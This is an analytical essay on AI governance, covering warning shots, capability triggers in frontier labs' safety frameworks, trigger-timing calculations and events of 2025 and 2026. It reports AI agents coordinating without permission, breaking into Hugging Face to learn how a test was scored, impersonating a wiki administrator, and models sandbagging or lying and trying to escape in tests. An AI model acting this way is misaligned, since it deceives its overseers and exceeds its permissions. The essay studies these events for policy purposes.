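| Aligned interests | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Solution ready | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| New treaty within a year | No | Yes | No | No |

Chernobyl is the only one of the four cases with all five conditions, but this rules out little, because five yes-or-no conditions can occur in 32 combinations. All four cases had an institution, so comparing them cannot show whether having one made a difference. It probably did after Chernobyl, since a new organization could hardly have produced two treaties by September.

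Aligned interests are the hardest condition to judge fairly. The main evidence for whether governments' interests were aligned is whether they signed, as they did in 1986 and refused to do in 2015. Alignment could help predict an outcome only if someone measured it before the negotiations. The people who chose the cases also knew how they had ended. The ozone hole is a counterexample to the condition that causes be clear, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole.

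The five conditions are still useful as a list of things to prepare, particularly institutions and draft solutions, but they do not justify predicting that an AI disaster meeting only three of them would fail to produce a treaty.

### A comparison of 85 countries

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem of hand-picked cases in their study of natural disasters, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They examined 85 countries that scored their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 measures for reducing the risk from floods, storms and similar events. They compared each country's disasters in 2007 to 2011 with how its scores changed from that period to 2011 to 2015. If shocks lead to reform, the countries that suffered most should have improved most.

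About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters generally reported slightly less than the others. The result was much the same whether the researchers measured disasters by deaths, people affected, economic losses or number of events, and it held after they adjusted for countries' incomes and starting scores. One possible reason is that rebuilding after a disaster leaves governments with less money for prevention.

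This is good evidence against the idea that disasters usually lead to better policy. It is weaker evidence about rare shocks, because the study counted a country as hard hit when its losses were above its own long-run average. Australia met that threshold for deaths with only 21, from storms and floods, which is too few to expect major changes in government. Floods are also familiar, whereas a warning shot is supposed to reveal a danger people did not believe in. The governments also graded themselves, and a bad disaster may have made some of them more honest about how unprepared they were.

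### Warning shots for AI

There is a reasonable case that a warning shot would help with AI. Many officials find the worst dangers too abstract to act on, and a real event would give them a concrete example to cite. Scandals and accidents have often led to laws within a couple of years. In 1972 Americans learned that government doctors had for decades left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to study the disease. Congress passed a law on research with human subjects in 1974. Accidents also teach engineers things they can't learn from theory. Investigators study every airliner crash in detail, which is a large part of why flying has become so safe.

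Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the opposite case in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Investigators can trace an aircraft crash to a particular part, but AI companies train their models instead of designing each piece, and often respond to bad behaviour with more training until the behaviour becomes rare. People learn much less from an accident if they can't find out what caused it.

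The supplement also argues that a clear warning may never come. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any disaster that people could stop would come from a weaker system, and might lead them to focus on a different problem. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could blame bad users and say the world needed better AI to defend itself. As with mad cow disease, people would react to a real event by drawing a conclusion that did not follow from it.

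COVID-19 is the supplement's main example of a missed chance. Some scientists make viruses more dangerous in the laboratory to study them, and experts had warned about leaks for years. The pandemic may or may not have started with one. The supplement argues that even a small chance that such work had killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, yet they were still largely unrestricted in August 2025. The argument is persuasive if the experiments are worth as little as the supplement says, which scientists who do the work would dispute. The uncertainty about the virus's origin also made the question a political quarrel, and it would probably be even harder to prove that AI had helped someone make a virus.

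Repeated near misses can even make a danger seem normal. According to the supplement, people around 2010 sometimes said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the public reacted little. Each incident makes the next one less surprising, so a somewhat more serious attempt may not be news. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was harder to ignore because it happened outside the laboratory.

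The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On several flights, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but the shuttle came back safely, and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986, on the 25th shuttle flight, a seal failed and all seven astronauts died. The earlier safe returns were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had carried a one in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would have had a 38% chance of happening. After a near miss, people who want to continue can always emphasize that nothing terrible happened.

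The two sides disagree more about what to expect than about what to do now. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the most advanced AI development without waiting for a disaster, but they also want people to be ready to use one if it happens. They point out that after terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organized the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States also overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. A group with a plan can use a crisis even when the plan does not fit the crisis. That could help people who want to restrict AI, but it could equally help those who want to build it faster for defence.

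Preparation is worthwhile on either view. The nuclear record also suggests that the least burdensome plans would be adopted fastest. A treaty requiring governments to tell one another about serious AI accidents would place little burden on them, as the notification treaty of 1986 did, and they might agree on it within months of a disaster. Limits on the most capable systems would burden companies and governments far more, as the Swiss amendment would have, and a single disaster might not be enough to get such limits adopted.

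## Capability triggers as recognition agreed in advance

A *capability trigger* is a level of measured or expected AI ability, fixed in advance, at which stated precautions become due. A government that sets one doesn't have to wait for a disaster before limiting AI, which would leave the timing to luck. NIST did something similar when it set a retirement date for 1024-bit RSA keys before anyone could factor one.

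A working trigger has five parts. The example in the table is the lower of two triggers for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks.

| Part | OpenAI's trigger |
|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Helping people make biological or chemical weapons |
| Test | Whichever evaluations OpenAI chooses to stand for the ability |
| Level | Meaningful help to a novice in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
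| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Precaution | Safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security |

This trigger sets a fairly clear level, but nobody can observe directly whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, so the trigger is only as reliable as the test for it. A critique published that April, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework contains very little about the tests and does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

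### From responsible scaling policies to if-then commitments

Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, traces the idea to early 2023, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked with the researcher Paul Christiano and others on a question for AI companies: which abilities, if they appeared in your models, would you be unprepared to handle safely today? For each ability it lists in answer, a company can name the safeguards it would need and promise to stop if they are not ready.

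Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised to write similar policies, and Painter put the number at up to 20 by the following February.

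In a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has written widely on AI risk, called the general form an *if-then commitment*. This is a promise that if a model has a certain ability, then certain safeguards must be in place, with a delay if they are not. It appeals because people who disagree about the future can sign the same promise. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away doesn't expect the "if" to come true soon, so the promise should be no burden to them.

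Painter adds that company managers tend to see safety work as desirable but optional. Once a policy links this work to future models, missing safeguards could hold up the next product, and he has seen companies hire more safety and security staff as a result.

The abilities that policies treat as dangerous have changed since 2023. Early policies focused on a model that could copy itself across the internet and fund itself through fraud. Painter came to think that automated AI research was the more important turning point, because nobody can confidently say what a model cannot do if it may soon improve itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have also shifted their focus toward automated AI research.

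### Three frameworks side by side

The Anthropic column below follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the Google DeepMind column follows the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of text | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Weapons trigger | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a second level for new weapons | Meaningful help to novices ("High"); new weapons, or production without human help ("Critical") | Enough help to people with modest resources to add severe expected harm |
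| Automated research trigger | AI could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles | As useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher ("High"); a superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace ("Critical") | AI progress speeds up substantially; a second level for fully automating a research team |
| Main precaution | Keep or improve current safeguards; add security, monitoring and outside review for automated research | Safeguards before release at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | Security matched to the level, and a written safety argument before release |
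| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders | Internal governance bodies |

The dangerous abilities are much the same in all three policies, but the precautions differ more. Only OpenAI's contains an outright instruction to stop, which applies because OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. Anthropic's now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

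### What the law adds

All three frameworks began as voluntary promises. Three sets of rules now give parts of them legal force.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026; signing the code is optional | Signatories define levels of risk in terms of ability, including one they have not reached, and estimate when they will reach it |
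| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The largest developers publish a framework with thresholds and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million and then $3 million |

A company that does not sign the European code must still assess and reduce severe risks under the Act, and show in some other way that it has done so. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

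None of these rules fixes the level at which an AI system counts as too dangerous. Lawmakers left that to the companies and mostly made it illegal for a company to break its own published promises. A company could therefore comply with a very high threshold, and one with a strict threshold takes on more legal risk than a careless rival. These laws are binding action by the definition used for asbestos and ozone, but they mainly require companies to write promises, disclose them and keep them.

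OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced in 2025 that the company was removing persuasion from its voluntary framework. The European code covers harmful manipulation, so persuasion returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its legal duties. OpenAI calls its approach to the subject exploratory, however. The legal document also covers smaller disasters, counting a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the voluntary framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

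### How early a trigger has to be

A trigger set at the dangerous level itself is too late, because safeguards take time to build and models keep improving meanwhile. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at ability *D*, ability doubles every *d* months, and the precaution takes *L* months to put in place. Ability doubles *L*/*d* times during the wait, so the trigger has to sit at

*D* / 2^(*L*/*d*).

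If ability doubles every 4 months and safeguards take 12 months to prepare, ability will double three times before they are ready, so the trigger should be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The trigger is then 20 hours. If a company starts work on safeguards at that point, its models will reach 40 hours after 4 months, 80 after 8, and 160 after 12, when the safeguards are ready.

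METR measures ability in roughly these units by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to a model. The tasks take people from a few seconds to many hours. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and a model's *time horizon* is the task length at which a curve fitted to its success rate crosses 50%. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised its measurements and reported a doubling time of about 4.3 months for the period since 2023.

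A model might also pass the trigger the day after a test, and nobody would know until the next one. This worst case adds the whole interval between tests, *T*, to the delay, which lowers the trigger to *D* / 2^((*L* + *T*)/*d*). The table applies this formula to the imaginary danger at 160 hours, with a 12-month response.

| Doubling time | No gap between tests | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
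|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 hours | 36 hours | 27 hours |
| 4.3 months | 23 hours | 14 hours | 9 hours |
| 2.15 months | 3.3 hours | 76 minutes | 29 minutes |

The bottom row shows what happens if the pace of progress doubles. This is now plausible, because Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for a doubled pace, judging by the models it expects to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing. By the end of 2025, models had passed all three levels in that row on METR's tests. So if 160 hours were the dangerous level, a year-long response should have started last year.

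Anthropic's first policy called for tests after every three months of post-training improvement, and the second version, in October 2024, lengthened the interval to six months. The company said the shorter interval had made teams rush. That is a fair reason, but if capability doubles every 4.3 months, the trigger would have to be about 40% lower to give the same warning with three more months between tests.

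The same formula shows which responses in the earlier histories would have been fast enough. The fractions below are based on the assumptions that ability doubles every four months and testing is continuous.

| Response | Lag | Where the trigger would have to sit |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties on warning and assistance, from the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 to September 1986 | 5 months | About two fifths of the dangerous level |
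| British dust rules, from Merewether's report in 1930 to December 1931 | 18 months | 1/23 |
| NIH guidelines, from the moratorium letter in July 1974 to mid-1976 | 2 years | 1/64 |
| Montreal Protocol, from the first warning in June 1974 to September 1987 | 13 years | 1/550,000,000,000 |

Thirteen years is 39 doublings. A trigger set that far below 160 hours would correspond to tasks that take a person about a millionth of a second. No such tasks exist, so every AI system ever built would have set it off. When a response takes that long to prepare, no trigger level can give useful warning.

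A shorter *L* can help. If nobody will take a trigger seriously below one sixteenth of the dangerous level, only four doublings, or 16 months, remain for testing, deciding and building. Most of the building therefore has to happen before the trigger goes off. A halt is the exception because a company can stop training within days, but this freezes only that company's models.

The formula has three limits. Nobody knows *D*, although an error there matters less than one might expect, since guessing twice the true level shortens the warning by one doubling time. METR's tasks are mainly in software, so results on them are weak evidence about weapons. The formula also assumes steady growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, openly relies on a similar assumption, that abilities will not make large jumps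 when computing power and research effort grow gradually. If one training run could take a model from an eighth of the dangerous level to all of it, the trigger would go off too late, however careful the calculation.

### A measured level or a forecast

Measurements are easier to check than forecasts, but they arrive later. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes one of each. The sign closer to a forecast is an AI agent that does research better than any person. The measured sign, which OpenAI calls the lagging indicator, is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and keeping up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that it had reached that level.

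Anthropic's equivalent is met if the company observes *or expects* a doubled rate of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. The faster pace must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not just from more staff or chips.

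A word like "expect" avoids the delay, but outsiders can hardly check a company's expectations about models it has not built. The definition has also been hard to settle. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI's help merely offset a slowdown from other causes. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could be responsible for most progress without meeting the threshold.

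Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how the company links each threshold to a score on its tests and forecasts when models will reach that score, so that it can prepare safeguards in time. This seems the most sensible arrangement, because a bad forecast may waste some preparation, but whether the safeguards apply still depends on the test score.

### Proof of danger or failure to rule it out

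A capability trigger also needs a rule for inconclusive tests. Precautions can apply only once there is proof that a model is dangerous, or they can apply until the company shows that it isn't. The Surgeon General took the second approach to social media in 2023, when he put the burden of proof on its defenders. Szilard's dispute with Fermi involved a similar argument.

OpenAI has used the stricter rule, treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied this rule to a model called Astra on 7 August. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level for cybersecurity (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*), so waiting for proof would have delayed recognition by 25 days.

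OpenAI uses a much faster version of the rule inside its laboratories. Automated monitors watch models that use tools during training and testing, and page the responsible staff when they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required for the activity it covers. Here *L* is half an hour because OpenAI settled the response in advance.

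The stricter rule becomes harder to satisfy as models improve. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. It still judged that its newest model fell short, but it had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the threshold was met. Applying the precaution to all new models is simpler than deciding case by case when every one is borderline.

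### A company's decision or an outsider's

Companies currently judge their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on risks that competitors create anyway. The company must get an outside review when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. The trust can also require a public or private review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They cannot stop a release, but in a public review they publish their criticisms.

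There is a decent argument for letting the company decide, because its staff know the model best and can act the same day, while each month of outside review adds a month to *L*. But the staff also have a conflict of interest, since they are deciding whether to delay their own product. Even the biologists at Asilomar, who had far less money at stake, tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous.

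Companies have started to give outsiders more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR and three other organizations work on site to evaluate its models and safeguards. This could give outsiders much of the insiders' knowledge without the delay, but it does not let them make the decision. Anthropic's policy goes further in principle and holds that third parties should ideally determine whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Only a law could require them to do so.

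### Abilities that tests miss

A model can have an ability that its testers fail to bring out. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the models was low. Users also keep finding better ways to use a model after release, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

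Harder tests are a partial answer, but they are running out. Painter describes tasks that METR designed to take researchers from leading laboratories eight hours. By early 2025, models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. He also distinguishes between trying out a model to see what it can do and giving it harder and harder tasks until it fails. Only the second shows the limit of its ability, and companies can easily blur the two in their reports.

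A better reply is to stop relying on inability. Painter suggests triggers based on how much people use a model for research, or on reports of incidents, together with safety arguments that rest on monitoring and control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Because this requirement would apply to every such run, no test would be needed to trigger it.

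### Models that notice the test

Deliberate underperformance, known as *sandbagging*, is more troubling, because even a good test could give a false result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that models may be more aware of being tested than the company believes, and may have stronger hidden abilities.

OpenAI tries to find a method of testing that overcomes the sandbagging, or else assumes a cautious upper limit for what the model could do. It also treats the ability to deceive testers as a danger with its own levels. At the lowest level, a model can recognize a test if prompted and may underperform when told to. At the middle level, it can reliably escape detection across many kinds of evaluation. This approach is useful because researchers can study deception while models are still bad at it, but it works only until a model reaches the middle level.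 After that, a low score on any other test is no longer good evidence of safety, so the other triggers lose most of their value.

### Thresholds rewritten under competition

A company that sets a threshold can usually move it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause regardless of what other developers did. It dropped that unconditional promise in a February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor near its level has good safeguards. In the most likely situation, a close race against at least one careless rival, the company says only that it would strongly consider pausing. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model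 without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change.

The argument about careless rivals has some merit. The United States stood to gain from limiting CFCs even if no other country limited them, but a company that pauses alone may lose its customers without making the world much safer. Karnofsky's version of capability triggers was always meant to lead to rules that bind everyone. METR's original proposal allowed a company to continue if it thought that stopping while rivals continued would make things worse, but the company had to tell the authorities that the overall risk was intolerable and press for government action.

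Some revisions are justified, since rules that are hard to revise can outlast the evidence for them, as NIH's did in the 1970s. Revisions are suspicious when a model is about to cross a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. The company said it aimed to strengthen safeguards, and the rewrite may do that. Outsiders would find this easier to believe if the company could tighten a threshold at any time but needed someone else's consent to loosen one that a model had nearly reached.

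### Early triggers and false alarms

A trigger set at an eighth of the dangerous level is designed to go off when nothing dangerous exists. This weakens part of the original appeal, because sceptics who expected the promise to require nothing of them must now take precautions years before any harm, or against harm that never arrives. Painter mentions that some frontier companies have fewer than 30 employees, and that one person told him strict security might take the whole team off research. People may also start to ignore the triggers after a few such alarms.

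The remedy is to match the precaution's cost (*C*) to the strength of the evidence, following the rule that acting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C* / *L* (where *L* is the loss avoided, not a delay). At one sixteenth of the dangerous level, the chance of imminent harm is small, so the trigger should call only for modest steps, such as designing safeguards and testing more often. At one half, it can justify holding back a release. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement works this way. It requires tighter security and is meant to show that the investments needed for the Critical level are well under way. A false alarm at the earlier trigger wastes some engineers' time, but without that trigger the company would reach the later one with a year of work still to do.

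## How AI triggers and warning signs have worked in 2025 and 2026

Since May 2025, AI companies have treated several of their own capability triggers as met, mostly without proof that a model was dangerous. In July 2026 they also had to respond to a real break-in. Nobody knows yet which of their precautions were necessary, but the dates already show who noticed what, on what evidence, and how long the responses took.

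### Safeguards adopted without proof

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before. Its policy required them for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for any model the company could not yet judge to be well below that level. Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the model had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models in internal tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

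Some of the safeguards were automated filters, called classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Others protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. One such safeguard limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. To use made-up figures, if the weights filled a terabyte and a thief could take only 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed, stealing them would take 100 days.

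Anthropic's previous model had not needed the safeguards, but the company expected that one of its next models might, so it started work early enough to have them ready. An early trigger is meant to allow this kind of preparation. Obsolete was more critical, because Anthropic had once promised to define the next level of safeguards before reaching this one and had since dropped the promise.

OpenAI made a similar decision eight weeks later, and other cases followed. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. It did so even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

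| Date | Model or company | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's level for help with weapons | Not ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High, biology and chemistry | Not ruled out |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google DeepMind's early alert for help with weapons | Test results |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High, cybersecurity | Not ruled out |
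| August and September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's Critical, cybersecurity | Not ruled out, then confirmed |
| November 2026 | Anthropic as a whole | Doubled pace of progress due to AI | Expected |

Nobody has shown whether Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent could have helped a novice build a weapon. The warnings may have been false alarms, or the safeguards may have prevented harm. Either way, the downside was modest, since Anthropic expected its filters to block some harmless questions and add moderately to its computing costs.

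A company can also look better protected than it is when judged by the date it adopted a safeguard. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules had a comparable weakness, since they led to only two prosecutions in 37 years.

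### How Anthropic came to say its threshold was met

The last row of the table is the most important because it concerns how fast every other ability may arrive. Anthropic's threshold is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress, due in substantial part to AI.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not reached its threshold for automated research. On 8 May METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how much its staff thought AI helped them, and METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR's other criticism, which proved more important, was that Anthropic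 had concentrated on whether AI could fully replace its researchers and so had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed them up before then.

Warnings also came from inside Anthropic. On 4 June, the company's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase (Fortune, 2026). They thought that *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people directing each step, "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

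Ordinary tests were becoming less useful for settling the question. That same month, METR (2026) tested the model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

On 14 August Anthropic published a second risk report, in which it said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private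 figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

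Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its next statements appeared in documents for investors. Zinner compared three versions, the first of which was Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened to it in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
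| 10 November | It had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" |

If the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thinks plausible, the determination of 10 November came at least 118 days late. If ability doubles every 4.3 months, it rises by almost 90% in that time. But if most researchers were right that the models had not crossed the threshold by then, the lag was shorter. The determination may even have come before the crossing, because a company can act on a forecast.

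Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom. Companies have legal reasons to tell investors about risks, which may have led to a disclosure that the safety policy alone would not have. But a prospectus is not neutral evidence, because listing a risk helps protect a company from later lawsuits and some investors may find fast progress attractive.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. It plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. On 10 November it said it was still "evaluating the implications". It did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

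### What METR could measure

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared five days before the determination. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

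The main public evidence was an index that combines scores on many tests. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Loosely interpreted as a range of probabilities, that interval implies about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. The interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The difference between 1.97 and 2 in the August report is therefore far too small to show whether the threshold had been crossed.

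Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and considerably weaken the finding, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. Newer, unreleased Anthropic models strengthened the finding, because they made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

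METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level, which would meet the policy's requirement that AI account for a substantial part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, but it thought other factors had mattered in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest.

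Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Szilard faced a similar problem in 1939, when the neutron counts that could alert a government could also help Germany. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it also suits the company. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could cost it future access to companies.

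### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling the researchers' speed

Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold had already been crossed, and that a doubled pace implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and used only the public version.

An example in Anthropic's policy illustrates Cotra's reasoning. Doubling the pace of progress turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which would take three years at its normal rate of threefold a year. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

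Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, with the speed of discovery proportional to the square root of each, then tripling that speed without more computing power takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra's range of two to three therefore becomes four to nine. She raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest improvements run out sooner when everyone works faster.

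In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model sped them up by about 12 times on average. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her calculation, but it supports the calculation only slightly, because staff voted by choosing emojis and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The programmers in METR's 2025 experiment had also been wrong about whether AI sped them up. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, tripling the speed of discovery would take about five times the labour instead of nine.

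### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which it was in the looser sense of the term.

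Evaluators had already been examining this kind of danger. In February and March, METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in May it published the results as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A more specific warning sign came from OpenAI agents that had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. On 26 May, some of them began posting under an administrator's name. The public learned of this only in early September, but Glyn Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier. If it knew before July, it had evidence before the break-in that agents could coordinate without permission.

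The responses came in the following order. Because the break-in is dated here only to July, the last column gives a range.

| Response | Date | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI treats Astra as possibly Critical for cybersecurity | 7 August | One to five weeks |
| METR publishes its investigation | August | Up to two months |
| President Trump announces a federal task force on AI | 4 October | Two to three months |
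| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | Three and a half to four and a half months |
| New federal law on AI safety | None by 5 December | More than four months |

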